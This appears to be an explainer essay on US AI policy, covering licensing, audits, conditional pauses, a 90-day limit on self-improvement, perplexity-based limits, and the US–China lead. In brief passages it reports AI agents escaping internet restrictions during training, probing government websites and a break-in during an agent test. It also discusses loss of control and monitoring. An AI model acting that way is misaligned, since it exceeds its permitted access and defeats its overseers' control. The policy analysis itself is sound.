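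Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, raises another objection to drug-style licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He thinks a general-purpose technology creates too many kinds of risk for one agency to handle, and that a licensing body would hold too much power and attract political pressure. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this objection by covering a manageable list of four risks: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. But there is still no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, the two dangers pause supporters worry about most.

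Amodei accepts that the comparison with aircraft may stop working, perhaps soon. He writes that the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, and that governments might then need much tougher measures.

### Would companies write their own rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Critics accuse AI companies of this in two different ways.

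Some say the rules would be too burdensome for smaller rivals. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because start-ups can't absorb its fixed costs as big labs can, according to an Axios article reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process so costly that generics never reach the market.

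High thresholds largely answer the complaint that standards burden start-ups, because most start-ups would be exempt. A start-up that grew large enough to compete at the frontier would still have to pay for audits and tests just as it caught up. Exempting small developers also creates a safety risk, since people can download some smaller models and remove their guardrails.

Others fear that the rules would be too light for the biggest companies. The Institute for Security and Technology expects developers' most lasting influence to come through the benchmarks. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would work with developers to write the methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, and would use measurements they supplied. Even if Congress passed a strict law, the companies could largely decide what counted as dangerous. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested an industry self-regulator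 modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart discuss this idea but prefer a new expert agency. A self-regulator might find skilled staff more easily, but it would give the companies even more say over what counted as dangerous.

Anthropic's record gives the critics some support. In his November essay, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training as well as releases. But the company's draft bill, from only weeks earlier, would limit the government to the narrow court procedure that Baker Botts describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said he agreed with much of the essay but that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". In comments quoted by the news site Common Dreams, he proposed a fair test, in which somebody writes the strong bill the essay describes and sees whether Anthropic supports it.

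The simplest protection against a lenient auditor is to stop the company from choosing its own. A regulator could assign auditors, rotate them every few years and pay them from a levy on the industry. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are already considering how to handle the conflict of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. The government could also conduct the audits itself. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so the usual reason for using private assessors, a large volume of work, hardly applies.

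Money need not be the main obstacle to hiring government evaluators. Fifty evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year in salaries, a fifth of the roughly $100 million a year that the June draft of the Great American AI Act implied for CAISI. Congress would have to let the agency pay far more than normal government salaries, and evaluators would have to wait before taking jobs at the companies they had examined.

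A legal mandate would also strengthen embedded evaluators. Karpf points out that supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it does so voluntarily and could stop. If the law guaranteed their access and their right to report directly to the government, the company could no longer end an inspection it disliked.

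Amodei's November plan addresses harm before release by requiring a risk assessment before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally. Companies would also remain liable for harm even if they followed all the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report on the plan. For a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, an assessor could check how the agents were isolated and how they would be monitored before the company switched them on. Neither check requires a theory of alignment, so standards have the best chance of preventing real harm here.

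Standards are much less likely to work against a model whose dangers nobody can measure. In an essay reported by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Approval could then become "safety-washing", letting companies take the same risks with official backing. Independent auditors wouldn't solve this, because even an honest expert can't certify what nobody knows how to test. Regulators could set limits well below the level they consider dangerous, as engineers do for a bridge's maximum load. But METR's lowest and highest estimates for Sol differed by a factor of more than 20. A safety margin that wide would also stop many harmless models, and would feel much like a pause to frontier companies.

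## Can a law slow development without stopping it?

A law could stop work only when a model proves dangerous, or it could limit how fast the whole industry advances. Both options fall between letting companies keep building and making them stop. The leading companies have already tried mild forms of both on themselves, which provides some evidence of how they work.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

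*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a conditional pause. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. The other developers would hear of the result and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the developer would isolate the model, find out why it failed and add safeguards. Work would resume only when the models met a safety threshold.

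If rivals must stop too, a company loses much less by reporting a danger it finds. A company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a competitor about to build the same thing. But the arrangement could also tempt a company that had fallen behind to fail its own test, because that would hold back the leader.

The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes developers pause:

| Version | What makes developers pause | What could go wrong |
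|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A company can ignore the pressure |
| Agreement | A promise to the other developers | Competition law may forbid the promise |
| Shared auditor | A single auditor tests several companies' models, and all of them agree to pause if any model fails | A company can refuse to sign |
| Law | A legal duty to test, and to pause after a failure | Legislators have to define failure |

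Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as an obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. They suggest that companies could avoid some of the problem by having an auditor or regulator relay the warnings. A statute would largely solve it, since companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. It would also bind companies that didn't want to take part. The FRONTIER Act's stop orders come close to this kind of legal requirement, but they would bind only the company with the dangerous model while its rivals carried on.

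The paper does not specify how badly a model must do to fail, or how alike two models must be to count as similar. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but those who agreed could still disagree about what "sufficiently" means. After METR's trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, the term looks harder to define than it did in 2023.

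### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay was about pacing, by which he meant that companies would continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

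NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses he gave for the extra time: fixing weak monitoring and test environments, doing alignment research, studying what happens inside models, and improving evaluations. He also suggested checkpoints at set levels of capability, where a developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing a model further or releasing it.

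In September Amodei didn't want to wait for Congress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should also set standards together voluntarily, because "passing laws can take time". By 30 November he was asking for legislation with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

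1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, internal use or training if the risk is unacceptable, but must follow a defined procedure.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
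4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three are mandatory standards, while the last two would slow development directly. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the fifth as a power for regulators to block the training or use of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. This is the September checkpoint, enforced by a government. It could stop a company completely, because a developer that reached a threshold before anyone knew how to build the safeguard would have to wait until someone did.

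Amodei wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most of these areas. thezvi agrees with that and with most of the list, but he doubts that risk assessments would restrain a company that didn't want to be restrained. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its actual policy.

### How much would a 90-day wait change?

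The speed limit is the most specific new idea in the November essay. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. According to Ekonomist's Turkish report, *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. The company could still do research with its staff and older models. Forethought, a research group, suggested earlier in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* that companies put development speed limits into their own safety policies.

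Suppose a company builds one model at a time, needs six months for each, and starts on the next as soon as it finishes the last. Without a wait, it produces four generations in two years. With a 90-day wait, the delay depends on how much research slows without the newest model. If staff and older models get half as much done during the wait, the company loses 45 days per generation, so each takes seven and a half months. If research stops altogether, each takes nine months.

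| Time to build each model now | Generations in two years, no wait | With a wait, research at half speed | With a wait, research stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 3 months | 8 | 5.3 | 4 |

The true effect at today's pace is probably smaller. Companies work on several models at the same time, and after they settle a model's design, training it may occupy their chips for months whether or not a better research assistant is available.

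The wait matters much more if AI research speeds up. If a company could build each successor in a month, it could produce 24 generations in two years. Under a 90-day wait, a chain in which each model helps to build the next could have at most eight new links in that time, even if training were instantaneous. A 60-day wait would allow twelve. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits these numbers, since the rule would hardly affect slow progress but would hold back a runaway loop. However, the rule would limit only the number of steps, so eight very large ones could still be too many.

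Nobody has good figures for how much a company would lose by working with an older model. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. But this compares AI with people, and estimating the loss would require comparing this year's model with the previous one.

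A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, none of which counts as significantly more capable. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, an aggregator that is not a strong source. Legislators could make small gains add up by comparing each new model with the last one that completed the waiting period.

Defining what the company may not do would be harder. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety work, but as Belrose points out, the same techniques often make models both safer and more useful. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so a law would also have to specify whether ordinary programming on the company's training systems counts as improving future models. An embedded evaluator could check the logs of who used a model and for what, but would need a clear rule to check them against.

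A cap on the growth of training compute would slow the industry more evenly. Suppose the compute allowed for the largest training run doubled every 18 months, instead of every five months as it does now. Companies would then need about 21 months to achieve the growth in effective compute that now takes them 12, if methods kept improving threefold a year, or about 17 months if methods improved tenfold a year. Inspectors could enforce the cap more easily than a rule about how a company uses its own model, though better methods would weaken it, as they weaken any limit on compute.

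### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

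In principle, Altman and Brockman go further than Amodei, who wants time to make powerful AI safe. They would limit even an AI that was already safe in the usual sense, and they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, which is surprisingly close to what pause supporters say. Their practical proposal is much weaker, because it relies on standards that the developers share. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal gives governments no specific role and does not settle where the first limit lies, who checks it or what happens to a company that breaks it.

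OpenAI does offer a way to measure progress. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that use perplexity, as Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reported. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

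log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A lower score means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores between about 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a typical probability of 37%, the 0.76 model gave it 47%, and a model in Pachocki's range would give it about 50%.

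Perplexity avoids one of METR's problems, because a model can't improve its score by finding a shortcut through a task. But Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still make large gains. Companies also measure perplexity on different texts, and OpenAI's come from internal code that outsiders don't have. Switching texts could easily change a score by more than 0.06, which is the gap between the 0.76 model and the start of the next window.

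PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't consider the labs' scores directly comparable. A regulator could get comparable scores by keeping a secret set of texts and running every company's model on it. Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure. His plan would supply the legal authority that OpenAI's lacks, so the two proposals would work better together than either would alone.

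### What did the companies' own pauses stop?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped some of their own work in 2026.

| Pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not given in OpenAI's November statement |
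| Anthropic, disclosed in August | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. It covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). News reports disagree about what triggered the September pause. Press Trust of India pointed to an agent that got past internet restrictions during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. By 30 November Altman and Brockman were writing about the pause as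 a past event. They said it had come at "a real competitive cost" but didn't describe what had ended it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused the riskier environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and halted outside cyber-security evaluations. It also held back a new model from internal use, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Amodei says no incident caused the November delay. The company wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of the new model's weights, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

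The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice if rivals keep going, but it sets back one model and doesn't lengthen later development cycles. Both companies also kept releasing frontier models during the autumn. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

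All these accounts come from companies with an interest in looking careful, and no regulator ordered the pauses or decided when they should end. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. However, Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the delay probably happened. But the news was at least five weeks old when Amodei presented it as a safety measure.

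Embedded evaluators could settle such questions by reading the training logs. Thezvi writes that the labs have so far given evaluators some access, but not the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Anthropic's record also shows how easily a company can change a promise to pause. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find that out.

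Some people suspect a commercial motive. Scientific American noted that the June call came days after the company had confidentially filed for its share offering. Whatever the motive, if a company drops a pledge because of its competitors, that is a good reason to put the pledge into law, where it would bind the competitors too.

### Too weak, or a pause under another name?

Sanders defends his own bill by comparing the AI industry to a driver heading for a cliff, who should brake hard and not just slow down. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* also reports a more technical objection from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, who thinks the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". He is right about the wait, because if each model now takes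 six months, a company under a 90-day wait could still double its pace, from four generations in two years to eight, the most the wait allows. The capability thresholds could slow it further, but only if regulators set them low enough.

Some supporters of pacing want only a slowdown. Dean Ball signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him as saying that most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Anyone who believes that safety research is already falling behind would expect it to keep falling behind under such a slowdown, though less quickly.

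It is also unclear how soon the government could act. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes starting with domestic rules. It has argued that the US government "could already require" companies to pace development with little setup time. A reader replied that no existing law lets anyone require this. Export controls took Anthropic's models offline in 2026, but it would be a stretch to apply them to an American company using its own model in its own offices. A lasting limit on the pace of development probably needs a new statute.

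From the opposite side, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei has thought about aligning AI but not the officials who would control it. He calls the plan "Skynet with a press office," as quoted by Freedom Bunker, and expects the big labs to write the rules and shut out newcomers. His worry about officials has some basis, because an agency that can extend a 90-day wait at its discretion could keep extending it for one company and not for another. Congress could limit this by setting a maximum wait and requiring written reasons for each extension.

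The capability thresholds come closest to a pause. Pachocki's example of a milestone for passing the first limit is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's chain of thought. If the law enforced the limit and researchers needed five years to invent that successor, nobody could legally build a model above the limit during that time. Companies could still build and sell models below it, and they would know what they had to achieve to get past it. They would have no such goal under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because its pause ends when a government department has its staff and rules.

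## Would China take the lead if only American companies slowed down?

Many officials in Washington oppose a slowdown because they expect China to use the time to overtake the United States. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip that Brookings played on its podcast about China. David Sacks puts the American lead at only six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

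Amodei shares the worry, and warned in September that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (quoted in Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Leicht and Singer report that China's foreign ministry dismissed his call as "fearmongering", so for now an American slowdown would be unilateral. What the US would lose by slowing down depends on the size of its lead and on how fast Chinese labs would advance without new American models to learn from.

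### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. By that measure, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can hack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with earlier American ones. On short tasks, the stronger of the two, GLM-5.2, matched a model released four months earlier, and on attacks against simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI warns that these results don't measure other skills.

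Developers' own results can make a model look closer to the frontier than it is. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published 35 test results when it announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But a joint American and British government assessment put Kimi K3's hacking ability about six months behind, Chris McGuire said in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

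Some estimates put the two countries almost level. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a gap of roughly two to three months, down from 12–14 months. Stanford University's AI Index found the top American model only 2.7% ahead, according to Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, but a difference in scores is hard to convert into time. Newer reports suggest a wider gap. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines a range of tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports these scores and says the gap could grow to nine months.

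Most of these figures measure how long ago an American model could do what the best Chinese model does now. Catching up with today's best American model may take longer. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the think tank IAPS expects a Chinese equivalent in February 2027, ten months later. However, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI promised one by the end of 2026. Seven months is a sensible working estimate of the lead, but it could easily be off by a few months in either direction.

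### How much does China depend on American labs?

Chinese companies do plenty of original research, but they also gain from fast-following, which means copying or learning from a leader's models, methods and published results. The best-known technique is distillation, which Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, describes as prompting one AI model to produce outputs that a developer can use to train another. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

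Distillation is attractive because a company can copy the results of reinforcement learning without paying for the training, which now takes more than half of American firms' computing power. The Hindustan Times article describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't fast-follow American labs. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP finds that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones and, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then uses distillation experiments to estimate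 that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months by copying American models. ChinaTalk suspects that fast-following as a whole is worth a bit more, because Chinese labs can also steal secrets, read about promising methods, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after American labs do.

The 13-month figure is sensitive to how fast methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, the effective compute behind the best models grows about 15-fold, and a lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would trail by about 12 months, close to IFP's estimate. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold improvement, the same lab would trail by only eight and a half months, and fast-following would account for just a month or two of China's position. According to ChinaTalk, American labs hold back their best models long enough to add about two months to the true lead, which its headline figures seem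 to leave out.

The evidence on distillation is thin too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that distillation can make a lab's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. IFP's 6.5 months corresponds to a factor of four, within that range. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the benefits vary greatly by capability, so an average in months may be badly wrong for the skill a government cares about most.

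The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that copying explains China's steady lag of a few months better than independent research does. But a steady difference in compute would produce the same lag, and Epoch AI tentatively favours that explanation.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides more direct evidence. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. According to a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase, he thought copying could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" the leaders. One company's experience isn't enough to measure the effect in months, but it suggests that fast-following matters and that a follower can't easily use it to overtake the leaders.

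### What would a year at half speed cost?

Suppose the American lead is seven months and American companies work at half speed for a year, making six months of progress. If Chinese labs advance independently, they make twelve months of progress and cut the lead to one month. If half of Chinese progress depends on following American labs, that half slows to half speed too. Chinese labs then make nine months of progress, six from their own work and three from following, and the lead shrinks to four months.

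More generally, suppose American labs work at a fraction *s* of their normal speed for *T* months, and a share *d* of Chinese progress depends on following them. Then, in months:

lead left = 7 − *T* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*)

| American speed for a year | Lead left if China is independent | Lead left if half of China's progress depends on following |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters | 4 months | 5.5 months |
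| Half | 1 month | 4 months |
| Stopped | China leads by 5 months | 1 month |

The last column is too optimistic because it assumes the slowdown would affect Chinese labs immediately. They would still have seven months of earlier American advances to copy. If they continued at full speed until they had copied them all, a year of American development at half speed would leave the United States about two months ahead instead of four.

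The example also assumes that half of each year's Chinese progress comes from copying, which IFP didn't measure. IFP estimated that copying recovers half of a 13-month lead. If copying kept recovering half of the difference, a year at half speed would reduce the lead to about three and a half months on IFP's own figures.

A year at half speed would therefore probably leave the United States slightly ahead. But if the lead is two and a half months, as Asia Society's figures suggest, China would finish the year ahead in both columns, by half a month to three and a half months.

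### Would a halt, a limit or longer testing cost the same?

A full American halt would be much riskier. Chinese labs could keep copying existing models and, at their present speed, would catch up in about seven months. After that, they would have nobody to follow. The six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter would be slightly shorter than the American lead, but a halt under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could easily outlast it. If the new department took eighteen months to open, China would be eleven months ahead by then, or five and a half months ahead if it progressed at half speed after catching up. A halt would also leave American chipmakers with fewer customers at home and a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China.

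Limiting compute should shrink the American lead less than a halt would, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. By IFP's figures, each doubling of the American compute advantage adds about three months to the lead. If American companies could use only half of their compute, their lead before Chinese copying would fall from 13 months to just under ten, and copying would reduce it to about five. With a quarter of their compute, they would still be about three months ahead after copying. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

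A limit on automated research is harder to assess. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to gain more and more from running their best models as researchers, and companies with more compute can run more of them. If only American companies had to stop, they would give up an advantage that might otherwise widen their lead. If a Chinese lab then started a fast loop of self-improvement, a lead of a few months might disappear very quickly. But Chinese researchers quoted in the Hindustan Times article suggest that such a loop may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation won't have. Congress could reduce the risk by suspending the limit if Chinese models came within, say, three months of American ones, although current estimates of the gap vary so much that this would be hard to judge.

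Longer testing before release might not shrink the United States' real lead over China. ChinaTalk reasons that if Chinese labs gain about six months by closely following American releases, and American labs hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from each one. The real gap would stay roughly the same and might even widen, though it would look smaller to the public, who would see only the older American models. This holds only if American companies can keep their unreleased models secure. They would also lose some sales, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of that money would go to Chinese competitors.

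Regulation has delayed model releases in China too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals.

Disclosure rules and basic tests barely affect the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of complying with laws like SB 53 at about 1% of training costs, and guesses that outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1%. Together, these would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold, which by IFP's figures would set the United States back roughly three days. A licensing agency that took months over each decision would cause a far longer delay if companies had to wait for permission to train.

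### What do chip export controls add?

Export controls affect the American lead more than most safety rules would. Astral Codex Ten cites an IFP calculation that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American compute advantage from between tenfold and thirtyfold to about twofold. A twofold advantage would give a lead of only about three months, compared with 13 months for today's sixteenfold advantage. By this rough measure, selling the chips would shrink the lead more than slowing American companies to half speed for a year would.

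The controls still have large gaps. 80,000 Hours reports that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the legal limits, and smugglers bring in others. But Chinese firms mostly rent chips abroad, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and take it home.

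Enforcing export controls can work. When Malaysia began requiring export permits under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Congress could tighten the controls further through the annual defence bill.

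Sacks's view that every month counts fits poorly with his record as White House AI adviser, when he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that exports keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That dependence would be a real advantage, but Astral Codex Ten doubts it would last, since China wants to make its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones.

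Cutting off distillation involves a harder trade-off. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have reduced the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, but Chinese labs will have to become more independent, so an American slowdown will hold them back less. The trade still looks worthwhile for the United States, because if the lead grew to 13 months, a year at half speed would leave seven months even against fully independent rivals. But the lead would take time to grow, so the United States would not yet have the larger lead if its government cut off copying and slowed American companies on the same day.

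Chip controls also make Beijing more suspicious. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik based on China's Global Times, quotes telecoms expert Ma Jihua, who sees American talk of slowing down as a way to pressure China. Both outlets have an obvious political interest, but Amodei did call for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay.

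### What is a lead worth if either side could lose control?

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. Nobody gave her a clear answer, and she concludes that the unspoken one is "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way won't slow down however large its lead becomes. American companies with a seven-month lead could use some of those months to make their models safer, but their lead would shrink by the same amount.

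Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how bad someone thinks losing control of AI would be compared with China taking the lead. Suppose a slowdown made it five percentage points less likely that an American company would lose control of its AI, but 20 points more likely that China would take the lead. Slowing down would be worthwhile if losing control were more than four times as bad as a Chinese lead. Someone who expects a loss of control to kill everyone would easily accept that trade, while someone who considers that outcome far-fetched, and expects an authoritarian government with the best AI to dominate other countries, would refuse it.

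Opponents of a unilateral slowdown can add that American caution does not protect against a careless Chinese lab. When the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber-attacks, The Decoder reports. If a lab like Moonshot developed dangerous capabilities first, the United States would have given up its lead and still faced the accident it was trying to avoid. But as long as Chinese labs depend on American models, faster American progress also helps them reach those capabilities sooner. 80,000 Hours expects China to match today's most powerful American models within about six months.

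The opponents also fear that a lost lead would be permanent, because whoever first automated AI research could pull away from everyone else. Asia Society rejects the idea that the AI race has a finish line and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because AI might speed up its own development in a way nuclear weapons could not. If self-improvement turns out to be fast, even a short American halt could be reckless unless China stopped too. This fear gives Congress little reason to reject safety tests that would set the United States back a few days.

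## Could an international pause be verified, and how soon?

If the United States and China both agreed to stop training larger models, each would want to check that the other had stopped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not yet peer-reviewed, divides this job in two. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declared AI chips are doing only what the country claims, and that it has no large collection of undeclared chips.

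Inspectors could start work at declared sites within months if the host country gave them enough access. Finding hidden chips is much harder, and gets harder every year as better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

### What would a country declare?

A country would register the serial numbers, owners and locations of its AI chips and list the data centres that house them. The data centre operators would keep logs of what the chips do, including every training run. In a 2024 MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up registers of chips and data centres in less than a year.

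Chips already sold are the weak point in verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but it has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Those chips probably have many owners, so a million is an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of its size.

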